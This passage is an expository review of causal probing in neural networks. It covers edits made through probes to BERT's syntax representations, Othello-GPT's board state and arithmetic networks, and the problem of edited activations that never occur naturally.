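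Tucker and colleagues used both probes and added nonlinear versions of the distance probe, with two and three layers. They trained all of them separately at each of BERT-large's 25 levels, counting the input vectors as one. (Nonlinear depth probes gave much the same results as the linear one.)

### Sentences with two structures

Tucker and colleagues used ambiguous sentences so that they could choose a new parse tree that still fit the sentence. Each sentence has two valid trees, and each tree implies a different output. They tested one BERT model that fills in a missing word and another trained further to answer questions.

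| Task | Sentence | Structure | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | She saw the boy and the dog | "were" |
| Missing word | The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling. | "The dog" begins a new clause | "was" |
| Missing word | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | The dog scratched the vet | A subject, such as "she" |
| Missing word | When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran. | The vet ran | An adverb, such as "immediately" |
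| Question | The tall women and poor men who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | Both groups were corrupt | "The tall women and poor men" |
| Question | The tall women and poor men who were corrupt paid the politician. Who was corrupt? | Only the men were corrupt | "Poor men" |
| Question | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | She saw him through the telescope | "The girl" |
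| Question | The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope? | The boy had the telescope | "The boy" |

There were 243 sentences of the first type, 60 of the second, 192 of the third and 144 of the fourth. For each sentence, Tucker and colleagues edited the same starting activations once towards each tree, then compared the probabilities of the outputs that each tree implies. Both edits disturb the activations, but disturbance alone gives no reason to expect the probabilities to move in opposite directions, so the pairing is a useful control.

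In the missing-word model, edits through the distance probes had the expected effect. With the three-layer probe, the edit towards "were" raised the probability of plural words at layers 6 to 14 and some others. At layers 4 to 21, it also made plural words more probable than the edit towards "was" did. In the sentences about the vet, the edit towards an adverb raised the probability of adverbs at layers 4 to 13, and the two edits differed in the expected direction at layers 5 to 19.

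In the first set of sentences, grammatical number goes together with the tree, so an edit towards the "were" tree might also change information about number, and the network could be responding to number alone. The choice between "immediately" and "she" in the second set doesn't depend on number, so this explanation wouldn't account for both results.

Edits through the depth probe produced no consistent change in either set, although that probe also scored well on ordinary sentences. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model appears to use a representation of syntax based on distances between words.

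The nonlinear distance probes decoded parse trees better than the linear one, and edits made through them had a clearer effect on the network's output. The argument for simple probes is that a flexible probe could do the parsing itself. But if it did, there would be little reason to expect its edits to move the network's predictions the right way. Testing the output is therefore another way to guard against an overly powerful probe, besides limiting it to linear functions. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) compared several families of edits and found that nonlinear ones were almost always more reliable than linear ones. It measured reliability by combining how fully an edit changes the intended value with how little it disturbs others.

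On the question-answering model, no probe produced a consistent effect. The answer depended more on which layer Tucker and colleagues edited than on which tree they chose. The probes were accurate on this model too, and the trees decoded from the edited activations had the intended structure. We would expect these results if the model contained syntactic information but didn't use it to choose answers. Tucker and colleagues offered this explanation but accepted that they couldn't prove it.

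### Are these adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A photograph altered this way can look the same to a person, but the classifier labels it as a different object. Editing an activation to change a probe's output uses the same mathematics, so the edit might exploit a weakness in the probe without changing the information the probe is meant to detect.

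Tucker and colleagues give three replies to the comparison with adversarial attacks. They want edits that change both the network's output and the probe's, whereas an attack needs to fool only one model. They also want the edit to produce a valid parse of an ambiguous sentence, whereas an attack on an image classifier is meant to produce a wrong label. Finally, they argue that an edit that changes only the probe's output still reveals a mismatch between the features that the probe and the network use.

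The first reply is convincing where the experiment succeeded. We wouldn't expect an edit that merely exploited the probe to make "were" more likely for one tree and less likely for the other. The second is weaker, because choosing a valid tree doesn't ensure that gradient descent reaches an activation the network would produce for that tree. The third doesn't help much with the question-answering model, because a mismatch on an unusual, edited activation may be weak evidence about what the network uses on ordinary sentences.

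*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) raises the more general concern that it is often impossible to ensure that an edit to an activation changes only information about the intended property. Without that assurance, the paper advises caution about any causal conclusion. Some gradient-based methods partly address this by keeping the edited activation within a small distance of the original, but a small edit can still change information about other properties.

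### Redundant copies and dropout probes

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) tests another possible explanation for the question-answering result, that a network might store the same information twice. If the probe reads one copy and the later layers read the other, an edit made through the probe leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

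Suppose an activation has two entries that always hold the same value, with (−1, −1) meaning "no" and (1, 1) meaning "yes", and the network uses the first entry to produce its output. A probe with weights (0, 1) is perfectly accurate. Editing (−1, −1) through this probe gives (−1, 1), which changes the probe's output to "yes" but leaves the network's output at "no". A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) is equally accurate, but editing through it gives (1, 1), which changes both outputs to "yes".

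A probe trained in the ordinary way may use only one of the two copies. Tucker and colleagues therefore applied dropout to the probe's input, randomly zeroing entries during training. Because any entry might be zeroed, the probe learns to use all the entries that help. The researchers switched dropout off before making the edits.

They first looked for redundancy in three versions of BERT-base by estimating how much information each half of a word's 768-number activation at layer 4 held about the word's depth. For the question-answering model, the first half held 2.7 nats, the second half 2.8 and the whole activation 2.8. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) If the halves held entirely different information, the whole should hold about 5.5 nats, so the halves overlap heavily. This doesn't show that later layers can readily use the depth information in either half.

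Edits through a depth probe trained with dropout did change the missing-word model's predictions. The 2021 conclusion that the model relied on distances and not depths therefore depended partly on how the probe was trained.

Edits through dropout probes also changed the question-answering model's predictions. On sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 shifted the prediction by at most 2 percentage points with an ordinary distance probe, but by about 20 points with a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller on sentences like those about the corrupt women and men and the boy with the telescope, but dropout increased them there too. The dropout probes were slightly worse at decoding parse trees, so higher probe accuracy can't explain the larger effects.

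The follow-up used a smaller version of BERT, different sentences and longer probe training than the first study, and the longer training by itself increased the effect of the ordinary distance probe. But the follow-up compared probes with and without dropout on the same models, so those differences don't explain the added benefit of dropout.

Spreading the edit over more of the activation also makes it more likely to change other values that the network uses, because a probe that uses every helpful entry may include some that only correlate with the parse tree. So although dropout makes a false negative less likely, it could make a false positive more likely.

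Tucker and colleagues also tested two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Edits towards different trees never shifted the models' predictions by more than 1 percentage point, with or without dropout. However, both models answered "follows" to every sentence pair in that test, so a smaller dependence on syntax would have been hard to detect. One of the models was also 99% accurate on a second set of sentences, so giving it the correct tree could hardly have improved its score.

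The last experiment used the edits to improve a question-answering model. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?", the verb "was" shows that the answer is the cabinet. Tucker and colleagues edited the model's activations at layer 4 towards the correct tree, and its scores on 288 such questions rose. Probes with more dropout generally helped more. With the highest dropout rates and the most extensive edits, the scores fell again, perhaps because the edited activations were too unlike those the model normally produces.

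### Syntax in later language models

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, applied the method to two sizes of GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, predicts each word using only the words before it. They used sentence openings such as "Even though the band left the party", where "the party" may be what the band left or the subject of a clause still to come. Their probes predicted the next step in building a parse tree, such as linking two words or moving on to the next word. They then edited the activations to favour one interpretation and measured the probability the model assigned to continuations such as "went on", which requires "the party" to be a subject.

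Eisape and colleagues compared three kinds of probe, and only edits through an MLP that compared pairs of words changed the predictions as expected. The effect was strongest at layer 2 of the smaller model, where continuations that treat "the party" as a subject became about eight times as likely on average, but they describe the effects as small in absolute terms. As with BERT's depth probe, a good decoding score didn't guarantee a useful edit. A probe that used the whole preceding text predicted individual parsing steps better, but edits through it didn't have the expected effect.

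In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between decoding and behaviour in a larger comparison that didn't edit any activations. They trained syntax probes on 32 language models and tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. The distance probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in the models' grammar scores, which was not statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, it explained less than 1%. This doesn't contradict the effects found in BERT, because a probe can be equally accurate on two models that use syntax to different degrees.

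*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies syntax mainly with interventions that require no training, instead of trained probes, because methods that learn from examples can overfit to them and then fail on other kinds of sentences.

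## What did edits made with probes show in a network that plays Othello?

Changing one piece in a board game changes which moves are legal, so we can predict the effect of an edit more exactly than with parse trees, where we can predict only that some words will become more likely and others less. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello to test whether a network's output matches these more exact predictions.

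### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, side by side in that order. Black may play on the empty square, which turns the white disc black. If the middle disc were already black, this row would not make the move legal.

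Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained, is an eight-layer transformer with activations of 512 numbers. It predicts the next move from the list of moves so far, where each move is a token for one of the 60 squares that players can choose. The input doesn't describe the board or the rules. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it had to learn which moves are legal but not which ones are good.

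After training, the network's most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of held-out positions, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have done this by memorising games, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was only 0.02%.

The obvious intermediate value is the state of the board, meaning whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The moves determine this state, but finding a disc's current colour requires tracking every flip. Computing the state would therefore be much harder for a probe than computing a² in the arithmetic network, because a² depends on a single input token.

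### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained linear probes, and nonlinear probes with one hidden layer, to predict each square's state from the activation at the latest move. The table shows the range of error rates across the eight layers, including those for a second version of the network trained on about 110,000 games from human championships.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
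|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its low error rates on the trained networks can't come from its capacity alone. Training the network changed the linear probe's error rates only slightly. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

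A rough calculation suggests that the linear probes could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones but not the colours of the discs. About 47% of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to the linear probes' error rates.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the linear probe with a predictor that uses only the list of moves. The predictor assigns each disc to the player who placed it, ignoring flips, and is right about 80% of the time. The linear probe was right 74% of the time, so its accuracy gives no evidence that the network tracks flips.

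### Changing one square

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the board state that the nonlinear probes decode. They edited activations by gradient descent, as in the counterfactual-embedding method, but repeated the edit at several layers:

1. Run the network on an unfinished game, and take the activation at the latest move after layer 4.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as changing E6 from white to black.
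3. Adjust the activation by gradient descent to lower the probe's loss for the new board.
4. Compute the next layer from the edited activation, then edit the result using that layer's probe. Continue through layer 8.
5. Take the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and compare them with those legal moves.

The researchers repeated the edit because attention in later layers uses information from earlier positions, where the activations still reflect the original board. In one example, they changed the disc on C4, and a probe at the next layer indicated that it had returned to its original colour. After further edits, the network stopped reversing the change.

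Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play could reach and 1,000 that it could not. For each board, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top N predictions and added the number of legal moves missing from them. As a comparison, they scored the network's original predictions, made without an edit, against the legal moves of the new board.

| Edited board | Average errors without an edit | Average errors after the edit |
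|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The two sets of moves being compared are the same size, so each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most about 60 of the 1,000 cases contained any error. Counterfactual accuracy was at least 94% on the reachable boards and 97% on the unreachable ones, even if a case counts as a success only when every move in the set is right.

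These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board state. Random damage to an activation might make a legal move less likely, but it would rarely produce exactly the moves that the new board allows. The probe was trained to predict board states, not legal moves, so the edit did not directly specify which moves to predict. Because the edits also worked for unreachable boards, they can't work only by recreating positions from the training games.

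The edits worked best when they started at layer 4. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier layers have not yet formed a reliable representation of the board, while edits that start too late leave the network too few layers to compute the new moves. They also tried penalizing changes to the probe's output on the other 63 squares, but this did not reliably reduce the errors.

The same edits can show which squares affect a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of a chosen move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effects were the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if expert players choose moves for strategic reasons.

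### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but changed the probe's labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so a black disc's label depends on whose turn it is.

A linear probe could decode the board state with these labels, reaching 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With black, white and empty as the labels, the best linear probe reached 75.0% and the best nonlinear probe 98.7%.

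To see why the choice of label matters so much, suppose an activation records two features of a position with a disc on E6. The first, u, is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The second, t, is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is.

| Player to move | Disc on E6 | u | t | u × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black (mine) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White (yours) | −1 | +1 | −1 |
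| White | White (mine) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black (yours) | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A probe for "mine" only has to read u, but a probe for "black" has to compute whether u and t have the same sign. This is the XOR problem, which a nonlinear probe can solve but a linear one can't, as the earlier example of two equal or unequal features showed.

If the network had stored the disc's colour instead of its owner, "black" would be linear and "mine" would not, because u = b × t, where b is the colour, with +1 for black. If the data included only positions with Black to move, "mine" and "black" would mean the same thing, and a linear probe would succeed with either label.

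A move in Othello is legal for either player if it traps "yours" between two of "mine", so a network that stores whether each disc is "mine" or "yours" can use one rule for both players in its later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that attend only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. They describe the original choice of labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

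Their baseline from an untrained network is a poor measure of how much training contributed, because its accuracy was 34% to 37%, well below the 61.8% they got by always guessing the most common state for each square at that point in the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, give a better comparison by reporting the share of errors that a probe eliminates compared with always guessing each square's most common state. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes eliminated 97.5% of these errors on a trained network, 57.7% on an untrained one and 79.2% when they read the list of moves directly. Garg's predictor that ignores flips is right only 81% of the time with the new labels, so the 99% accuracy of linear probes is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

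### Editing by adding a vector

The new labels also made the edits simpler. In the example above, we can always change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by increasing u. To change it from white to black, we would have to increase u when Black is about to move and decrease it when White is.

For a linear probe with a softmax, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the activation x is

∂L/∂x = Σ p_c w_c − w_new

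Here w_c is the probe's weight vector for state c of the chosen square, p_c is the probability it gives to that state, and w_new is the weight vector for the new state. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds some of w_new and subtracts a mixture of the square's three weight vectors. Nanda and colleagues replaced the whole procedure with one addition at each layer:

x′ = x + α w_new

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Each layer has its own probe and so its own w_new. The researchers tested this edit on 1,000 cases and also tried erasing a disc by adding the vector for "empty".

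| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent through a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's colour | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The figures are again average error counts. The simple addition worked at least as well as gradient descent. It is also easier to interpret because it changes the activation in one known direction, whereas a nonlinear probe's gradient can point in a different direction for each activation.

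Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could also decode whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting the "flipped" vector reduced the average error from 1.686 to 0.486. This edit was less accurate than changing the disc's owner directly.

The network may not always need the whole board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board state, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough once most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the board state after move 30 still reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. The successful edits show that the network uses the board state, but it may also have other ways to find legal moves.

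Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, traced how later layers turn the board state into moves. They found that simple rules about the squares, such as "this one is empty, the next is yours and the one beyond is mine", accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in layer 5. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a given move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern did. This tenfold difference supports the rules, but the move usually kept much of its probability, so other parts of the network must contribute.

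### Shared structure across the squares

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 weight vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Its design treats "E6 is mine" and "E7 is mine" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions can be built from shared parts. Their probe learns a vector r_s for each square, a vector f_c for each state, and a linear map M that turns the activation h into a matrix B. The score for square s being in state c is

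score = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

In a toy version with two squares, let r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1), and let f be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the first square is mine and the second is yours, then B = r₁ × 1 + r₂ × (−1) = (1, −1). Changing the second square to "mine" means adding r₂ × (1 − (−1)) = (0, 2), which gives B = (1, 1) and leaves the first square unchanged. Every edit to the second square uses r₂, and changing any square from "yours" to "mine" increases f by 2.

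The tensor-product probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each state. It had 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method to compress the ordinary probe to about the same size, its accuracy was only 85%, so the tensor-product form captures structure that generic compression does not. The learned square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares, a much higher share than when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations.

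To test the structure by intervention, the researchers changed B as in the toy example, converted the difference back into a change in the activation, and added it at every layer. The network's predicted moves matched the edited board with almost no errors, even when several squares were changed at once. However, the researchers tuned the edit strength separately for each test position, which makes a low error count easier to achieve.

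Ordinary linear edits worked equally well, so this test doesn't show that the network itself builds the board from separate square and state vectors, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found that their probe's parameters could reproduce the ordinary probe's weight vectors almost exactly, and they suggest that linear directions in other networks may also be projections of a richer structure.

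### How far the result extends

Later studies have found similar results in other networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested the hypothesis on several language models with new probing methods. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, cite that paper as evidence that the finding holds across network designs. Brodjian and colleagues also cite a study in which similar edits to a chess-playing network produced moves that were legal on the edited board.

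Chawla and colleagues trained each network on two games with different rules. In one variant, a move removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. Adding vectors from a probe trained on ordinary Othello changed the network's moves in this variant nearly as well as adding vectors from the variant's own probe. The two sets of vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A successful edit doesn't show that the probe has found the one direction the network uses, since a partly different direction can work nearly as well.

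The training data affect how consistently a network treats the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a network trained on championship games. It could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem. The championship network also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns more generally that probes may wrongly suggest that a network has a sound model of its world.

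The rules of the game matter too. Brodjian and colleagues trained networks of the same design on standard Othello and three simpler games. In two of these, a player can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour without trapping anything, and one of the two also removes flipping. The third removes flipping but keeps the usual rule for placing discs.

Brodjian and colleagues edited each network in two ways. The first was gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, repeated across layers as in Li and colleagues' experiment. The second was a single change at one layer, along the smallest vector that moves a linear probe's scores towards the new board. They scored both on the squares where the edit should change whether a move is legal. A score of +1 means the predictions match the edited board, and −1 means they match the original. The probe column gives the share of errors eliminated,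 as before.

| Game | Linear probe | Gradient edit | Single linear edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 97.5% | +0.83 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, with flipping | 94.7% | −0.06 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 98.8% | −0.96 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 100% | −0.97 | −0.95 |

On standard Othello, both edits worked about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards, which supports Li and colleagues' result. The linear edit also worked when made at just one layer, which Li and colleagues had thought unlikely to be enough. It worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards, even though the board was still easy to decode there. By then, the network seems to be computing its moves from information it has already extracted from the board.

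In the simpler games, the board was about as decodable as in standard Othello, but the edits mostly failed. The last row is easy to explain, because with standard placement and no flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's square determines its colour. The network has no need to represent colour separately from position, and no training game has a disc of the other colour on the same square. A linear probe still scored 100%, even on an untrained network.

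The game with adjacent placement and no flipping is harder to explain, because legal moves still depend on the colours of the discs. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network to do the reverse of a probe, producing an activation from a description of the board. When they trained it only on positions at the same point in the game as the edit, replacing the activation with its output changed the moves as intended, with a score of +0.86. This did not work at points where the other player was about to move. So the game-playing network could respond to a changed board, at least in these conditions, even though edits along the directions the probes found did not produce that response.

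## Why did counterfactual embeddings fail on arithmetic networks?

Counterfactual embeddings failed on the arithmetic networks that Lepori and colleagues trained, but not in the same way that gradient edits failed in the Othello-like games without flipping. The gradient edits left the networks' predictions almost entirely in line with the original board. In the clearest arithmetic case, the edited network stopped giving its original answer but did not give the new one, even when the edit targeted a value that the network uses.

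### Two negative tests

The first test used the network for a² − b². Lepori and colleagues edited the activation at P just after the attention block, so only the MLP block and the unembedding step remained to compute an answer. They made the edits through linear and nonlinear probes for each of the four candidate values. The table shows how often the probe output the new value after an edit and how often the network gave the answer that value implies.

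| Value edited | Linear: probe output changed | Linear: implied answer | Nonlinear: probe output changed | Nonlinear: implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| −b² | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| a + b | 100% | 1% | Edits failed | 0% |
| a − b | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

For a = 5 and b = 3, changing a² from 25 to 49 should change the answer from 16 to 40. The network gave the implied answer in about 1% of such cases. There are 113 possible answers, so an answer unrelated to the edit would match about 0.9% of the time.

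We would expect this result for the sum and the difference if the network squares and subtracts. It is surprising for the squares, because other tests, covered in the next section, show that the network uses both squares. In one test, swapping a learned part of this same activation nearly always produced the implied answer. The network can therefore respond correctly to a changed square at this point, but it did not when the change came from following a probe's gradient.

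The linear probe for a + b had 0% accuracy on held-out problems, yet edits made it output the chosen sum every time. Gradient descent can change the output of a probe that detects nothing as easily as that of one that works, so a changed output isn't evidence that the edit changed the value itself. Edits mostly failed to change the outputs of the nonlinear probes for the sum and the difference. Those probes may have given the same output for every input, which would explain both their 1% accuracy and the 1% success rate for a − b, but Lepori and colleagues did not investigate this.

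The second test used the network that solves two tasks, where nonlinear probes can also decode a remainder of the number that the current task ignores. Editing this remainder should leave the answer unchanged, which makes the test more informative. Lepori and colleagues made all the edits through nonlinear probes, and this time they also recorded how often the network kept its original answer.

| Task | Value edited | Needed for the task? | Probe output changed | Original answer kept | Implied answer given |
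|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a mod 29 | Yes | 100% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 1 | b mod 31 | Yes | 100% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 1 | Remainder of c | No | 100% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | a mod 29 | Yes | 100% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 2 | c mod 23 | Yes | 100% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | Remainder of b | No | 100% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

If the method worked, editing a needed value would almost always make the network give the answer implied by the edit, and editing an ignored value would almost always leave the original answer unchanged. Instead, the results were nearly the same in all six rows, so they can't be used to tell which values the tasks need.

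### An edit that works only on the probe

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the network uses the squares because all their other methods support this, although the first test alone would suggest otherwise. They suggest that the edits act as adversarial examples for the probe and make the activation unusable to the network.

The second test directly supports the claim about damage, because the network lost its original answer even when the edit targeted an ignored value. The claim that the edits exploit the probe is an inference. Training a second probe for the same value on separate data could test it. If the second probe still output 25 after an edit that made the first output 49, the edit would have exploited a peculiarity of the first probe. Agreement between the probes would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because two probes trained in similar ways may share a weakness. *How Reliable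 are Causal Probing Interventions?* uses such validation probes to score edits to BERT, and *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) does the same for Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M. Lepori and colleagues report no such check.

The arithmetic results weaken one defence of the method. Tucker and colleagues had said that their edits differed from adversarial attacks because they were meant to change the network's output as well as the probe's. The edits to the two-task network usually changed both outputs but were still uninformative, because a changed output is evidence of use only if it changes as the hypothesis predicts.

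The earlier two-dimensional example shows how an edit can change the probe's output, leave the feature the network uses unchanged, and cause damage elsewhere. The probe had weights (3, 4), and the edit moved the activation from (−1, 0) to (−0.28, 0.96), raising the probe's score from −3 to 3. Suppose the network's answer depends on the sign of the first entry. That entry is still negative, so this part of the computation still gives "no".

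Now suppose that in unedited runs the first entry is always −1 or 1, and the second always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The probe classifies all these activations correctly, because its score is between −3.8 and −2.2 for "no" and between 2.2 and 3.8 for "yes". Its large weight on the second entry causes no errors here, but an edit along the probe's direction moves that entry to 0.96, well outside its usual range. If a later neuron computes ReLU(z₂ − 0.5), it outputs 0 for every unedited activation but 0.46 for the edited one. This could disturb the network's answer to another part of the problem.

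Limiting the size of the edit would not solve the problem in this example. The gradient edits in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* can change each entry by at most a fixed amount. Here, that limit would have to be at least 3/7, or about 0.43, for any edit to flip the probe. Even at the smallest such limit, an edit that reached the boundary would set the second entry to 0.43, well outside its natural range.

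### Activations that never occur naturally

Other interventions can also produce unnatural activations. Grant, Han and colleagues studied how often this happens and when it matters in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations the network produces without intervention.

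Even swapping one entry between two natural activations can cause divergence. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it falls outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape in which every swap stays inside is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

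They used the earth mover's distance to measure divergence in language models. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud can move to match the points in another. For example, points at 0 and 2 on a line must move an average distance of 1 to match points at 1 and 3.

Grant and colleagues tested three interventions: adding the difference between the average activations in two conditions, replacing each activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a version of distributed alignment search. For each edited activation, they also identified a natural one that the edit should have approximated. Two samples of natural activations also differ somewhat, so they used the distance between natural activations as a baseline. All three interventions produced activations that were farther from the natural ones than this baseline.

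The study did not test counterfactual embeddings, which are even less constrained to resemble natural activations than the three interventions it did test. Those interventions build their edits from real activations, while counterfactual embeddings come from gradient descent on the probe's error alone.

Divergence can be harmless if the aim is to find out what later layers respond to. In one of Grant and colleagues' constructed cases, two parts of an activation vary together, but later layers use only the sign of the second part. As an invented example, the natural activations might be (1, 1) for one input and (3, 3) for another. Copying the second entry of the first activation into the second activation gives (3, 1), a combination that never occurs naturally. The second entry is still positive, so the output stays the same.

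Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the claim it is meant to support. A layer that reads 4z₁ − 3z₂ is unaffected by our edit of (0.72, 0.96), because 4 × 0.72 − 3 × 0.96 = 0. But each term changes by 2.88, so the edit could mislead someone studying the two terms separately.

The constructed harmful case is a network that takes an activation with four entries and adds up the outputs of three units:

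u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

A positive total means class A, and a total of zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. The intervention adds the average A activation minus the average B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), natural | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
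| (0, 1, 1, 0), natural | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), natural | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

The last row shows the edited version of the first B activation. Its class changes to A, as intended, but the whole total comes from u₃, which is zero for every natural activation, so the edit works by a route that the network never normally uses. If we move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), all three units output zero and the class returns to B.

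In slides on this work, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. The edit supports only the weaker claim, because it shows that u₃ can produce class A but not how the network normally recognises that class.

An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and an input that represents the context. In some contexts the edited activation still gives A, but in others it gives C, which no natural activation would give there. Testing only the first kind of context would not reveal the problem.

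### Keeping edits close to natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues average the activations from inputs that already have the values the edit should produce, and use that average as the intervention's target. Suppose we wanted to change a² from 25 to 49 in the arithmetic network and leave b² at 9. Four problems have a² = 49 and b² = 9, since a can be 7 or 106 and b can be 3 or 110. The target would be the average of the activations from those four problems.

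For an edited activation ĥ and a target t, the additional loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as it. Grant and colleagues multiply this loss by a small weight and add it to the usual loss for distributed alignment search, which measures whether the intervention produces the predicted output.

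On a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on the loss reduced the earth mover's distance without making the interventions less accurate. On a small artificial classification problem, a modified version of the loss, used alone, reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for the usual loss. The directions learned with the modified loss also worked better on a different set of classes. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence went with higher accuracy on unfamiliar data, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

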